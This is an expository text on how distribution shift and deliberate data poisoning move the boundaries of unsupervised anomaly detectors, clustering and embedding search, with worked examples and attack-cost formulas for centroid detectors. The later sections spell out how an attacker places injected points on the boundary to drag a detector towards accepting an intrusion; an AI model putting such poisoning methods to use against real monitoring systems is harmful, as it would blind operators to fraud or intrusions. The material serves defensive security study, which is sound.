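# Distribution shift and poisoning in unsupervised anomaly detection, clustering and embedding systems

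## What anomaly detectors and embedding systems learn, and who can write to their input

Anomaly detection is the search for observations that deviate considerably from some idea of what is normal. Banks use it on card payments, companies on login records and network traffic, and engineers on jet engine vibration. Most of it is unsupervised, meaning that nobody labels the training data, because examples of fraud or intrusion are too few and too varied to learn from. The software instead builds a model of normal data and raises an alarm when an input departs from it. Clustering, which sorts data into groups, and embedding systems, which turn texts or images into vectors and compare them by distance, also learn from unlabelled data. All three learn what counts as "normal" or "similar" from whatever data arrive, so the model can change when the data change, and anyone who can send data can try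 to change it on purpose.

### Score, threshold and boundary

The usual formal picture, as Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, set it out, begins with a distribution that normal data follow, with density $p^+$. The anomalies are the points where that density is low:

$$\mathcal{A} = \{x : p^+(x) \le \tau\}$$

Here $\tau$ is a threshold. In practice nobody knows $p^+$, so a detector instead computes an anomaly score, which measures how far an input lies from what the detector has learned as normal. The operator sets a threshold on this score, and the boundary is the edge of the region where scores fall below it. If harmless inputs follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, about 95% of them lie between −1.96 and 1.96. A detector that treats this interval as normal has a boundary of two points and flags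 the other 5% of harmless inputs, so its false positive rate, α, is about 5%. The false negative rate is the share of attacks that it misses. Tightening the boundary lowers the false negative rate but raises α, and the right balance depends on the application.

The operator generally sets the threshold from data as well, by scoring the training points and picking the value that leaves a chosen share of them above it. *Anomaly detection using data depth* (2022) remarks that thresholds rarely stay fixed permanently, because the distribution or company policy changes. So retraining can both move and resize the normal region.

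Training data are seldom clean. Ruff and colleagues model them as a mixture of normal points (a share $1-\eta$) and undetected anomalies (a share $\eta$). The larger $\eta$ is, the more the detector's boundary shifts to include the anomalies. Several standard methods implicitly assume that anomalies are spread evenly over the whole space. That seems tolerable for faulty sensors, but it is a poor assumption about an adversary, who can place every point where it has the most effect.

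### What each method keeps from its data

The simplest case is the centroid detector, whose behaviour under attack Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out in detail. It learns a single point, the mean (centroid) of its $n$ training points:

$$c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i$$

The score of an input is its distance $\|x - c\|$ from the centroid, and anything beyond a fixed radius $r$ counts as anomalous. The boundary is therefore a sphere. (With a kernel, a function that compares points as if they lay in a richer space, the same sphere can trace quite complicated shapes in the original data.)

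The *k*-means algorithm learns $k$ centroids instead of one and assigns each point to the nearest. The boundary between two neighbouring clusters runs halfway between their centroids, and the distance to the nearest centroid can serve as the anomaly score.

Linkage clustering learns a tree of merges rather than a set of centres. It starts with every point as its own cluster and keeps merging the two closest clusters until one remains. The analyst then cuts the tree at some height to obtain groups. In single-linkage clustering, the distance between two clusters is the distance between their two closest members, so one pair of points can determine a merge.

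DBSCAN, the best-known density-based method, takes a radius and a minimum count from the user. A point with at least that many neighbours within the radius is a core point. Core points within the radius of each other join the same cluster, along with their neighbours, and the remaining points are noise. The algorithm learns which dense regions connect, and the clusters can have any shape.

Principal component analysis (PCA) learns the subspace spanned by the few directions along which the centred data vary most. If the rows of a matrix $W$ hold those directions, the anomaly score of a centred input $x$ is its squared distance from the subspace, $\|x - W^\top W x\|^2$. An input far from the mean can therefore still score low if it lies close to the subspace.

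An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses each input through a narrow middle layer and then reconstructs it. Training reduces the reconstruction error on the training data, and the error on a new input is its anomaly score. An autoencoder with only linear layers learns the same subspace as PCA, while non-linear layers let it fit a curved surface.

The last method, nearest-neighbour search over embeddings, needs an encoder, a model that turns an input into a vector (its embedding) so that similar inputs lie close together. The system stores the embeddings of its records and looks up the closest ones for each new input. The distance to them can be used as an anomaly score, while a search engine returns the nearest records as results. Once the encoder exists, there may be no further fitting. The stored records then serve as the model, so adding one record can change the results for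 queries near it.

Embeddings are useful because distances between raw data are a poor measure of similarity. Ruff and colleagues give the example of a dog whose fur resembles a cat's. Pixel by pixel, an image of the dog may be closer to one of that cat than images of different cat breeds are to each other. Practitioners also run the older methods on embeddings, so both the encoder and the detector learn from data.

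### Why operators retrain

If an operator trains a detector only once, on vetted data, later inputs cannot move its boundary, but normal data change over time. Kloft and Laskov point out that network traffic varies with the time of day and that a computer's system calls depend on the programs it is running. A taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US standards agency NIST (2025) mentions detectors for industrial control systems, which operators often retrain on data from the running plant because the monitored signals drift. Distribution shift is the general term for a change over time in the distribution that the inputs come from, and drift is the term for a gradual shift.

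A detector that keeps learning needs some policy for old data. With a growing memory, it keeps the influence of everything it has received. For the centroid detector, a new point $x$ then gives

$$c' = \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)c + \frac{1}{n}x$$

where $n$ goes up by one each time. A point at distance $r$ moves the centroid by $r/n$, which is a thousandth of the radius when $n$ is 1,000 and a millionth when $n$ is 1,000,000. The detector hardens with age. That is good protection against an adversary and bad news for an operator whose traffic has honestly changed.

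With a sliding window, $n$ stays constant and each new point pushes out an old one, $x_i$:

$$c' = c + \frac{1}{n}(x - x_i)$$

If the detector keeps a fixed-size window and drops one point for each new one, its centroid never becomes harder to move, whether by legitimate change or by an attacker. Kloft and Laskov show that an unconstrained attacker needs only a linear number of points against a window, but exponentially many against a growing memory. They list several rules for choosing the point to drop: the oldest, a random one, or the one nearest to the new point. Another option is to subtract the current mean instead of an actual point. This rule requires storing only the centroid, and the weight of old data is multiplied by $1 - 1/n$ at every update, so it never reaches zero.

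Operators can also restrict which points enter the training data. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) studied a spherical detector that retrains only on points it has already classified as normal. This acceptance rule keeps out obvious outliers and limits how far any single point can pull the model. It does not stop gradual poisoning, often called a "boiling frog" attack, in which the attacker moves the model in small steps using points the detector accepts.

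### An adversary who can append

Poisoning means adding or altering training data so that the learned model serves the attacker. An attacker has to break in to alter stored data, but can often add data without breaking in, because the system is designed to collect data from strangers. Kloft and Laskov describe this difference using file permissions, giving their attacker "append" permission but no "write" permission. He can read traffic on its way to a server and send his own, but he cannot alter the data stored on the server.

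In malware research, for example, analysts gather samples with honeypots, machines that deliberately expose known weaknesses so that malware will infect them. Biggio, Ariu and colleagues (2013) observe in *Is Data Clustering in Adversarial Settings Secure?* that anyone who writes malware can send a few crafted samples to a honeypot without access to the rest of the collection.

The attacker's influence then depends on quantities that an operator can at least estimate. Two of these are the injected share ν, the fraction of incoming training data the attacker controls, and the window $n$, the number of points the current model is fitted to. The false alarms that the attack causes also limit it, since an operator who notices the false alarm rate α rising may intervene.

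Kloft and Laskov measure the success of an attack on a centroid detector by the relative displacement $D$, which is how far the centroid has moved towards the attacker's target, in units of the radius. Suppose the attacker wants the detector to accept an input three radii from the centroid. The centroid must move two radii closer before the sphere reaches the input, so he needs $D = 2$. The number of points he needs to achieve this depends on the limits he faces and requires a separate calculation.

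### Poisoning, evasion and false alarms

Barreno and colleagues classified attacks on learning systems along several axes, and most later work uses some version of their scheme. They use "attack" for what targets the learner and "intrusion" for what targets the computer behind it.

Their first axis is influence. A causative attack, such as poisoning, changes the training data. An exploratory attack does not affect training and instead targets the finished model, either by probing it or by evasion. In evasion, the attacker disguises a malicious input so that the model accepts it, without changing the model.

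Attacks also differ in the damage they do. An integrity attack produces false negatives by getting intrusions classified as normal. An availability attack, as the 2006 paper defines it, produces so many errors of both kinds that the system becomes useless. Kloft and Laskov define the terms more narrowly, using integrity for false negatives and availability for false positives. Their definition is more useful for anomaly detectors, where the practical question is whether the attacker wants to hide something or overwhelm the operator with alarms. Barreno and colleagues also place attacks on a scale from targeted (one particular intrusion must get through) to indiscriminate (any intrusion will do).

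| | The attacker wants to hide something | The attacker wants false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Training data change | Poisoning moves the boundary until a chosen intrusion counts as normal | Poisoning makes the detector reject so much legitimate traffic that the administrator turns it off |
| The model stays as it is | Evasion (or "mimicry"): a malicious input imitates harmless ones | "Red herring": junk inputs set off alarms |

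Sources sometimes label the same attack differently. Kloft and Laskov class their centroid attack as causative integrity, while NIST lists it under availability poisoning. Causative integrity looks right by NIST's own definitions, because availability poisoning is meant to degrade the model on all inputs, and moving a centroid towards one target serves to get that target accepted. The industrial-control attacks in the same NIST passage have a similar problem, since their stated effect is that real attacks go undetected. It is safer to judge an attack by its effect on the two error rates than by its label.

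Clustering fits the scheme only with some adjustment. Biggio, Ariu and colleagues note that a clustering algorithm has no separate test phase, so there is no finished model to evade and an attacker can only work through the data that go into the clustering. There is no "malicious" class either. They therefore redefine an integrity attack as one that changes the grouping of particular samples while leaving the rest mostly alone, for instance by hiding malware inside an existing cluster. An availability attack worsens the whole clustering as far as possible. (They reserve the word "poisoning" for this second kind, which is narrower than the usage here.)

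### What the attacker knows

NIST distinguishes white-box attacks, where the attacker knows everything about the system including its training data, from black-box attacks, where they know little or nothing and can at most send queries and read the replies. In gray-box attacks, the attacker's knowledge is somewhere in between. For clustering, an attacker with full knowledge knows the data, the features, the algorithm and its initial settings.

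Most theoretical work on poisoning assumes that the attacker knows a great deal about the system. Part of the reason is Kerckhoffs's principle, an old rule from cryptography that a system's security must not depend on keeping its workings secret. Another reason is that anomaly detectors train on ordinary traffic, so an attacker who can watch the same application can collect roughly the same data and fit roughly the same model. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov concede that exact knowledge of the training set is generally unrealistic, but argue that an attacker can use a substitute set from the same distribution, and that assuming exact knowledge allows a worst-case analysis. The attacker can also learn from the system's responses. Barreno and colleagues remark that if he knows the algorithm, a few well-chosen probes may reveal enough about the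 boundary.

A theorem that limits what an all-knowing attacker can achieve also limits a less-informed attacker with the same permissions. But an experiment in which an all-knowing attacker succeeds is only weak evidence that an outsider would. Even an attacker who works out exactly which point in feature space would move the boundary most may have no practical way to write a file, request or sentence that maps to that point. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov call this a strong disadvantage for the attacker in earlier work on kernel methods, and it is at least as serious when a neural encoder produces the vectors.

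### Two cases that strain the definitions

When a popular concert goes on sale, thousands of people may send a ticket shop requests that look nothing like the previous day's, causing its detector to flag them. These alarms are false positives caused by distribution shift, not an attack. Ruff and colleagues call such inputs novelties, points from a new region of a changing distribution of normal data, and the right response is to update the model.

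Suppose an attacker hires a network of machines to send the same requests as legitimate users, in the same order, to move the centroid. The detector's update and final boundary are identical, but this is poisoning because the definition depends on the sender's purpose. The detector doesn't receive that purpose as an input, and whether timing or origin can reveal it is a hard problem in its own right. Legitimate traffic can also shift the boundary so that an intrusion falls inside it. An attacker who exploits this gap is carrying out an exploratory attack rather than poisoning, because other people's traffic moved the model.

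The other awkward case is an attacker whose inputs are all individually harmless. He sends valid requests, the server answers them, and each request scores below the threshold. This is still poisoning, because the definition depends on what the data do to the model and for whose benefit, not on whether the data are dangerous. In the attack that Barreno and colleagues analyse, the best place for the injected points is exactly on the boundary, where the detector still accepts them. The attacker sends the intrusion later, as a separate input, once the boundary has moved far enough to include it. Such a stream fits Ruff and colleagues' category of group anomaly, a set of points that are each normal alone but abnormal together. A detector that scores inputs one at a time cannot detect it.

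The effect of the harmless stream also depends on the retraining regime. If the operator trained the detector once and then froze it, the same stream sent with the same intent does not move the centroid, and the intrusion the sender was preparing for will still raise an alarm.

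## How ordinary change in the data moves clusters and boundaries

Honest data change in several ways, and each affects a detector differently. It helps to write the density of normal data as a mixture of groups, such as web browsing, video calls and nightly backups:

$$p^+(x) = \sum_j \pi_j \, p_j(x)$$

Here $p_j$ describes where the points of group $j$ lie, and $\pi_j$ is that group's share of the data. When backups grow because the company stores more files, their group moves, so its $p_j$ changes. When staff start working from home and make more video calls, the proportions $\pi_j$ change, but each call looks the same as before. A new group adds a term to the sum, as the crowd of ticket buyers did in the concert example.

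What counts as anomalous can also change. If a company bans remote logins at night, those logins become violations, but their log entries look the same as before. An unsupervised detector receives only the inputs, so it can't detect the new rule, and someone has to change the model or its threshold by hand. The other changes do leave traces in the inputs, which drift detectors look for (a later section covers how well they work).

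### A boundary that moves although the groups do not

Take *k*-means in one dimension with $k = 2$, and suppose the data are 100 points at 0 and 100 points at 10. The centroids sit at 0 and 10, and the boundary halfway between them is 5. Now 100 new points arrive at 14. With only two centroids available, the best fit puts the new points in the same cluster as those at 10, and the second centroid becomes

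$$\frac{100 \cdot 10 + 100 \cdot 14}{200} = 12$$

The boundary moves to 6. A point at 5.5 switches from the right-hand cluster to the left-hand one, although neither original group moved and no new points appeared near it.

Other kinds of shift can produce the same boundary:

| Data | Second centroid | Boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 100 points at 0, 100 at 10 | 10 | 5 |
| The group at 10 moves to 12 | 12 | 6 |
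| The group at 10 stays, and 100 points join at 14 | 12 | 6 |
| Same three places, but 50 points at 10 and 150 at 14 | 13 | 6.5 |

An operator who watches only the boundary therefore can't tell a moved group from a new one, but the two produce very different anomaly scores. If the group at 10 has moved to 12, the centroid is also at 12 and every point still scores 0. If a new group has joined at 14, the centroid is still at 12, but there is no data there. All 200 points in its cluster now score 2, including the 100 that never changed, while an intrusion at exactly 12 would score 0.

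The damage comes from having too few centroids for the number of groups. With $k = 3$, the new points would get their own centroid and the boundary at 5 would stay put. DBSCAN would also give them their own cluster, provided its radius is smaller than the gap of 4. But an operator who picked $k$ on last year's data had no reason to leave a spare centroid. (If the new group lies beyond 20, the best two-cluster fit instead merges the groups at 0 and 10, a sudden kind of change that a later section analyses.)

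### Fixed thresholds and fixed shares

One common policy is to set a threshold once and keep it, as in the Gaussian detector from the previous section, which accepts everything between −1.96 and 1.96. Even with no anomalies in the data, this detector's false positive rate α rises from 5% to about 17% if the mean of the harmless data drifts up by one standard deviation, and to about 52% if it drifts up by two.

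In *ShiftSplit-AD*, Muhamath (2026) measured an extreme case on photographs of bottles. A threshold that flagged 5% of clean, undamaged bottles flagged 100% of them when the images had random pixel noise.

The other common policy is to flag a fixed share of whatever arrives, such as the top 1% of scores. This prevents a flood of alarms, but it caps the number of anomalies that the detector can catch. Out of 10,000 inputs, the rule flags 100. If anomalies make up 3% of the data, there are 300 of them, so even a detector that ranks every anomaly above every harmless input misses 200. In general, if the rule flags a share $q$ and anomalies make up a larger share $\eta$, then

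$$\text{false negative rate} \ge 1 - \frac{q}{\eta}$$

which is two thirds in this example. The rule also fails in the other direction. If anomalies fall to 0.2% of the data, at least 80 of the 100 alarms are false. The number of alarms is 100 in both cases, so the operator gets no hint from it that anything has changed.

### Ten years of traffic to a honeypot network

In *AnoShift*, Dragoi, Burceanu and colleagues (2022) made an early attempt to measure how much ordinary drift harms anomaly detection in practice, using detectors that are now dated. Their data were logs that 348 honeypots at Kyoto University recorded between November 2006 and December 2015, with 14 features per connection, such as its duration and the type of service. They trained the detectors on normal traffic from 2006–2010, then tested them separately on held-out data from those years, data from 2011–2013 and data from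 2014–2015.

Their main measure was ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal point. Guessing gives 50%. These are six of their eleven unsupervised detectors:

| Detector | What the score measures | 2006–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepSVDD | Distance from the centre of a sphere in a learned embedding | 92.7 | 87.0 | 34.5 |
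| LOF | How sparse a point's neighbourhood is | 91.5 | 79.3 | 35.0 |
| Isolation forest | How few random splits isolate the point | 86.1 | 75.3 | 27.2 |
| COPOD | How extreme the point's values are | 85.6 | 54.2 | 50.4 |
| BERT | How badly a small language model predicts hidden fields | 84.5 | 86.1 | 28.2 |
| Autoencoder | Reconstruction error | 81.0 | 44.1 | 20.0 |

On the last two years of data, only COPOD stayed above 50, and just barely. The autoencoder's value of 20 is much worse than chance, because it means that in four out of five random pairs the normal connection got a higher score than the attack.

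Dragoi and colleagues looked for the cause by measuring distances between the yearly datasets. Normal traffic from 2014–2015 lay far from the normal traffic in the training years, while the later anomalies lay close to it. So attacks had moved into a region that the detectors had learned as normal, changing what counted as anomalous there. The mix of traffic also changed, with requests to DNS, the service that looks up internet addresses, rising from 4% of the traffic in 2013 to 37% in 2014.

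A change in the proportions of groups can do harm even if every group stays where it was. Suppose a detector flags 5% of harmless DNS requests and 0.5% of all other harmless traffic (made-up rates). Its overall false-alarm rate α is 0.7% when DNS makes up 4% of the harmless traffic and 2.2% when it makes up 37%. The rate roughly triples even though individual connections look the same as before.

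More recent training data didn't help here. The BERT model scored 28.6 on the 2014 data after training on 2006 and 2007, but only 21.2 after training on everything up to 2010. Distillation, in which each year's new model also learns to match its predecessor's predictions, beat ordinary training by about 3 points on average but reached only 23.1 on 2014. Training with labels didn't prevent the decline either. XGBoost, a standard classifier trained on labelled attacks, fell from 99.8 to 38.7.

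These results show that drift can be catastrophic, but not that it usually is. Dragoi and colleagues were searching for a dataset that shifts, and the system logs they also examined showed no clear shift. The normal traffic came from a single added server that handled mail and DNS for one domain, so the collapse may partly reflect that machine. Some of the earlier decline depends on preprocessing. When the researchers stopped sorting three of the features into bins, the autoencoder's score on 2011–2013 rose from 44.1 to 86.8. The collapse in the last two years remained, with the score rising only to 30.8.

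### New groups in tables, new lighting in photographs

Recent studies have mostly created the shift deliberately, which makes its type easier to identify. In *When Normality Shifts*, Huang, Qiao and colleagues (2026) tested how detectors perform when new groups appear in tabular data. For each of 15 public datasets, they ran *k*-means on the normal records, trained only on part of the largest cluster, and put all the other clusters in the test set with the anomalies. Detectors that rank anomalies well on standard splits performed poorly, with an average ROC-AUC (from here on, on a scale from 0 to 1) of 0.60 for deepSVDD, 0.64 for LOF and 0.65 for isolation forest. MCM, a detector from 2024, reached 0.80. The test is harsh because the training data omits whole clusters of normal records, whereas a real operator would usually have seen at least a few examples of each.

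With images, researchers can change the lighting without changing the object. *Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shift* (2023), an early benchmark of this kind, showed that existing techniques for making classifiers robust to shift did not carry over to anomaly detection, because they need labelled anomalies. Later papers still report large drops in performance. On MVTec, a standard collection of product photographs, *Robust Distribution Alignment for Industrial Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shift* (2025) gives the detector CFLOW-AD a detection score of 91.6 on clean images and between 51 and 61 under four kinds of corruption. In *Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision* (2026), replacing the background with random textures lowered popular detectors' scores by 1.7 to 16 points and sometimes changed which detector scored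 highest.

A newer collection, MVTec AD 2, includes at least four lighting conditions for every scene. According to *SuperAD* (2025), the detector MSFlow lost 51.1% on a measure of how well it locates defects when the test images mixed lighting conditions. The 2026 challenge described in *SuperADD* (2026) uses this collection and ranks entries separately on the mixed-lighting images. Robustness can depend on the measure used. *Reproducing INP-Former* (2026) compared two settings of the same detector under a lighting change. One lost 5.1 points at deciding whether an image contained a defect and 4.3 at locating it, while the other lost 1.7 and 9.3 points, respectively. The individual numbers are noisy because there was a single training run and only 4 to 12 normal images per comparison.

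An anomaly score measures distance from normal data, but not the cause of that distance. Muhamath tried to infer the cause from how the differences are spread across an image. The method compares each patch of the image with the most similar stored patch, then separates the differences into a pattern common to many patches and a remainder concentrated in a few. This was meant to put lighting changes in the common pattern and defects in the remainder. On AeBAD-S, a set of aero-engine blade photographs with real changes in viewpoint and lighting, scoring only the remainder raised ROC-AUC from 0.678 to 0.729. But on four ordinary MVTec categories it lowered the average from 0.989 to 0.913, because real defects also contain broad, correlated patterns.

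Cao, Nghiem and colleagues (2026), in *NFAD*, measured this overlap directly. They altered the brightness, colour or background of normal images and recorded the 32 directions in which the embeddings moved most. They then took the difference $r$ between a patch's embedding and the one their model expected, and computed how much of it lay in the subspace $V$ of those harmless directions:

$$f = \frac{\|VV^\top r\|^2}{\|r\|^2}$$

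On AeBAD-S, $f$ was 0.420 for defective patches and 0.421 for normal ones, both about ten times what a random subspace would give. The value for defective patches would be much smaller if defects pointed in directions of their own, so one can't tell from the direction of a difference whether lighting or damage caused it.

Removing the harmless directions from every patch still helped, and the full system reached a ROC-AUC of 0.910 on AeBAD-S. The removal seems to shrink normal and defective differences by similar proportions, which preserves the contrast between them while reducing the effect of the lighting. Cao and colleagues also used a larger encoder and trained a second network, so the gap to Muhamath's 0.729 doesn't measure the value of this step alone. The operator has to guess in advance roughly how conditions will change, but neither this method nor Muhamath's learns from the inputs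 it scores, so those inputs can't move the boundary.

### Updating the model on the inputs it scores

Test-time adaptation instead updates a deployed model on the unlabelled inputs it receives. Methods differ in which part of the model they change. M2N2, a 2024 method for time series with several variables, adjusts all the weights of an autoencoder. *CANDI* (Kim, Mok and colleagues, 2026) freezes the autoencoder and trains only small correction modules attached to its input and output. The detector in *Leveraging Intermediate Representations of Time Series Foundation Models for Anomaly Detection* (2025) changes no weights. It keeps a memory bank of embeddings and adds new ones that differ enough from those already stored, which improved detection on drifting data.

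Adding an entry to a memory bank can reduce the distance from an input to its nearest neighbour but never increase it. At a fixed threshold, the new entry can therefore remove false alarms but not create them, and it can also make the detector miss an anomaly it previously caught.

Methods that change weights usually work in a loop. The model scores a stretch of data, trains on some of those points, and then scores the next stretch with its updated weights. M2N2 trains on the points that score below the anomaly threshold. This applies the acceptance rule that Barreno and colleagues studied in 2006 to a neural network.

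The acceptance rule handles sudden legitimate change poorly. If a new normal group appears far outside the boundary, its points score high and the rule rejects them, so the model never learns the group. The rule also accepts any anomaly that happens to score low. It handles gradual legitimate drift better, because most points at each step still fall inside the boundary.

Kim and colleagues therefore look for false alarms among the flagged points. They first collect normal validation samples that scored above the threshold, which are known false alarms. If a newly flagged sample's embedding is very close to that of a known false alarm, the method treats the sample as a false alarm and trains on it. It also trains on some samples that scored below the threshold.

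They tested this on a water treatment plant and on five server machines, chosen because their normal data shift a lot. On the machine where the frozen detector did worst, it had a ROC-AUC of 0.451, while M2N2 reached 0.640 and the new method 0.717 (at the loosest of three thresholds). On another machine, the values were 0.719, 0.772 and 0.867. On the water plant, both methods improved on the frozen detector by about 0.06 and scored almost the same.

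Choosing better samples was not enough on its own. When Kim and colleagues mined false alarms but updated the whole autoencoder, the F1 score on the water plant was 0.22, compared with 0.64 under M2N2. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of anomalies caught. They attribute the lower score to the updates distorting the embeddings that the mining step relies on.

### Learning anomalies as normal with no attacker present

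Since nobody labels the incoming data, some of the points that an adaptive detector trains on as normal will be real anomalies. Kim and colleagues counted them on two machines. On the first, 497 of the 4,332 supposed false alarms (about 11%) were anomalies, and another 178 anomalies entered training because they had scored below the threshold. The detector therefore trained on 675 of the 943 anomalies in that machine's test data as normal. On the second machine, 76 of the 310 supposed false alarms (about 25%) were anomalies.

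Its ROC-AUC still rose from 0.719 to 0.867, presumably because the same updates included more than 18,000 normal samples. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign of robustness to moderate contamination. That seems fair for the overall ranking, but an average over all anomalies can't show whether one kind has become easier to miss. If the model scores each input before training on it, training on the first anomaly of a kind doesn't affect that anomaly's score, but it can make later ones of the same kind harder to detect. An attacker could exploit this, as a later section describes.

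Adapting a detector to new data can also make it perform worse than leaving it unchanged. Huang and colleagues' method trains on test records that it confidently labels as normal and pushes away those it confidently labels as anomalous. With its safeguards, the method raised average ROC-AUC on 15 tabular datasets from 0.783 without adaptation to 0.841. Without the step that ties new records to known normal ones, the average fell to 0.643. It was 0.659 when the model adapted to the test records alone and did not retain the normal patterns it had learned earlier.

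Huang and colleagues blame hidden anomalies and forgetting. Their experiment doesn't separate the two, but it does show that the automatic labels can be poor. On a dataset of fetal heart recordings, between 2% and 26% of the records labelled normal in each of the first four rounds were anomalies. On a dataset of handwritten digits, almost all the records labelled anomalous were normal, so the method was pushing away normal data. Performance evidently depends on more than label accuracy, because adaptation still improved ROC-AUC on the digits from 0.41 to 0.73, and both of the weakened versions did even better.

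Mao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Normal-Only Updates Are Not Enough*, tested what happens when a detector updates using perfect labels. They compared three versions of an autoencoder: a frozen one, one that updated on points scoring below a threshold, and an "oracle" that used the benchmark's own labels to update on normal points only. No operator could run the oracle, but it removes one source of error. They ran nine time-series benchmarks with four optimiser configurations and five random seeds, for a total of 180 settings. They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a detector ranks anomalies above normal points, and counted a gain as clear if it exceeded half a percentage point.

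| Result compared with the frozen detector | Settings |
|---|---|
| Both the threshold rule and the oracle gave a clear gain | 27 |
| Only the oracle gave a clear gain | 63 |
| Neither gave a clear gain | 90 |
| Only the threshold rule gave a clear gain | 0 |

In the 63 settings where only the oracle helped, the threshold rule probably picked the wrong points. It may have included anomalies or excluded shifted normal points, and the comparison can't show which. The 90 settings where neither helped are more surprising, because the oracle never trained on a labelled anomaly.

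Training on normal points lowers their reconstruction error, but the objective doesn't keep the error on anomalies high. Suppose a normal point scores 4 and an anomaly scores 5. If an update lowers the normal point's score to 3 and the anomaly's to 2, the model has improved on its training objective but now ranks the normal point as more anomalous than the anomaly. Mao and colleagues found that the oracle's updates reduced reconstruction error on the points they used in all 180 settings, but detection got worse in 75 of them.

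Whether adaptation helped depended mostly on the benchmark. The oracle's average effect was +45 percentage points on GECCO, +33 on PUMP, close to zero on two sets of spacecraft telemetry, and −9 on Daphnet, a set of recordings from sensors worn by people with Parkinson's disease. Four benchmarks account for 80 of the 90 settings where neither version helped. The evidence therefore amounts to nine data streams rather than 180 independent trials, and Mao and colleagues' 95% confidence interval for the share of settings where neither version helped runs from 19% to 81%. The benchmark labels may also contain mistakes, although moderate changes to them did not change most outcomes.

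More careful selection did not remove the problem. In a smaller check with 45 settings, a selection rule modelled on Kim and colleagues' gave a clear gain in 13, compared with 10 for the plain threshold rule. Adding correction modules like theirs reduced that number to 7. Kim and colleagues' own gains came mostly from machines with pronounced shift, where a frozen detector's performance can degrade most. An operator without labels can't easily tell whether a new data stream behaves like GECCO or like Daphnet, and a falling reconstruction error isn't enough to decide.

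## How far injected points can drag a centroid

Several detectors in the previous section learned anomalies as normal by accident. An attacker can cause the same error deliberately. Nelson and Joseph (2006) calculated how much data this takes for a centroid detector that keeps all its data. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact*, extended the calculation to detectors with a fixed window and to attackers who control only part of the traffic. Their longer 2012 journal paper also analysed a defence based on false alarms.

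The detector starts with $n$ clean points whose mean is $c_0$, keeps its radius $r$ fixed and updates after every point it accepts. The attacker can only append points, but he knows all of this and can see the current centroid. He wants the detector to accept a target $A$ outside the sphere. If $a$ is the direction from $c_0$ to $A$, as a vector of length one, then the relative displacement after $i$ points is

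$$D_i = \frac{(c_i - c_0)\cdot a}{r}$$

The dot product counts only movement towards the target, so sideways movement adds nothing.

### Why the best point lies on the boundary

The detector discards any point outside the sphere, so a useful injected point has the form $x = c + b$, where $b$ is at most $r$ long. If the new point has weight $1/n$, the centroid moves by $b/n$ and $D$ increases by

$$\frac{b \cdot a}{n\,r} \le \frac{1}{n}$$

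The two sides are equal only if $b = ra$, which puts the point on the boundary in the direction of the target. A point further out would move the centroid further, but the detector would reject it. A point halfway to the boundary in the same direction moves the centroid half as far towards the target, and so does a point on the boundary 60 degrees away from that direction.

Each update moves the sphere a little, and the attacker places his next point on the new boundary. Taking the largest possible step each time is also the best long-term plan here, because the size of the next step doesn't depend on where the centroid is.

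### A detector that keeps everything

With a growing memory, the $k$-th injected point has weight $1/(n+k)$, so the best attack achieves

$$D_i = \sum_{k=1}^{i} \frac{1}{n+k} \le \ln\left(1 + \frac{i}{n}\right)$$

The inequality holds because the sum is smaller than the area under the curve $1/x$ between $n$ and $n+i$. Solving for the number of points gives

$$i \ge n\,(e^{D} - 1)$$

For $n = 1{,}000$ and $D = 3$, the attacker needs about 19,086 points. Each further radius multiplies the total number of points by $e$, about 2.7, because the attacker's earlier points are averaged into the centroid along with the clean ones, so each new point moves it less.

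Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, shows that the problem is equivalent to stacking blocks so that the pile reaches as far as possible over the edge of a precipice. His version also covers a detector that retrains in $T$ rounds instead of after every point. All the points in one round face the same boundary, so a round moves the centroid by less than one radius however many points the attacker sends. His best plan is to make the total amount of data grow by the same factor in every round, and he then needs

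$$i \ge n\left[\left(1 - \frac{D}{T}\right)^{-T} - 1\right]$$

In the example with $n = 1{,}000$ and $D = 3$, the attacker needs 255,000 points with four rounds, about 34,400 with ten and about 20,000 with a hundred. With three rounds or fewer, the attack is impossible. Infrequent retraining therefore hinders the attacker, but it also slows the response to legitimate changes in the data.

The protection also depends on how much clean data the detector starts with. Barreno and colleagues first analyzed a detector that starts with none. In that case, the first injected point moves the sphere by a full radius, and eleven points are enough to reach $D = 3$. They then added $N$ initial points to the model and obtained the bound above, in which the attacker's effort is proportional to $N$.

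### A detector that forgets

Now suppose the window has a fixed size and the detector subtracts the current mean at each update, the rule that Kloft and Laskov call average-out. Every injected point then has weight $1/n$, no matter how many came before it, and

$$D_i = \frac{i}{n}$$

This result is exact for the best attack. The table compares it with the result for the growing memory, for a detector that holds 1,000 points when the attack starts.

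| Displacement needed | Points, fixed window | Points, growing memory |
|---|---|---|
| 0.179 | 179 | 196 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,718 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 6,389 |
| 3 | 3,000 | 19,086 |
| 5 | 5,000 | 147,413 |

The difference is very large for distant targets but almost disappears for nearby ones, since $\ln(1+x)$ is close to $x$ when $x$ is small. The first row matters most in practice, because 0.179 is the largest displacement that any exploit required in the web-traffic experiment described below.

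A growing memory also has the advantage that $n$ may be very large by the time the attacker arrives. If the detector has already absorbed a million points, the attacker needs about 196,000 more to move its centroid by 0.179. But a fixed window of a million points gives nearly the same protection, and either choice makes the detector slow to adapt (a later section covers this trade-off).

Changing the rule for discarding points doesn't protect the fixed window. If the detector drops a random point, the expected displacement is again $i/n$, because a random member of the window lies, on average, at the centroid.

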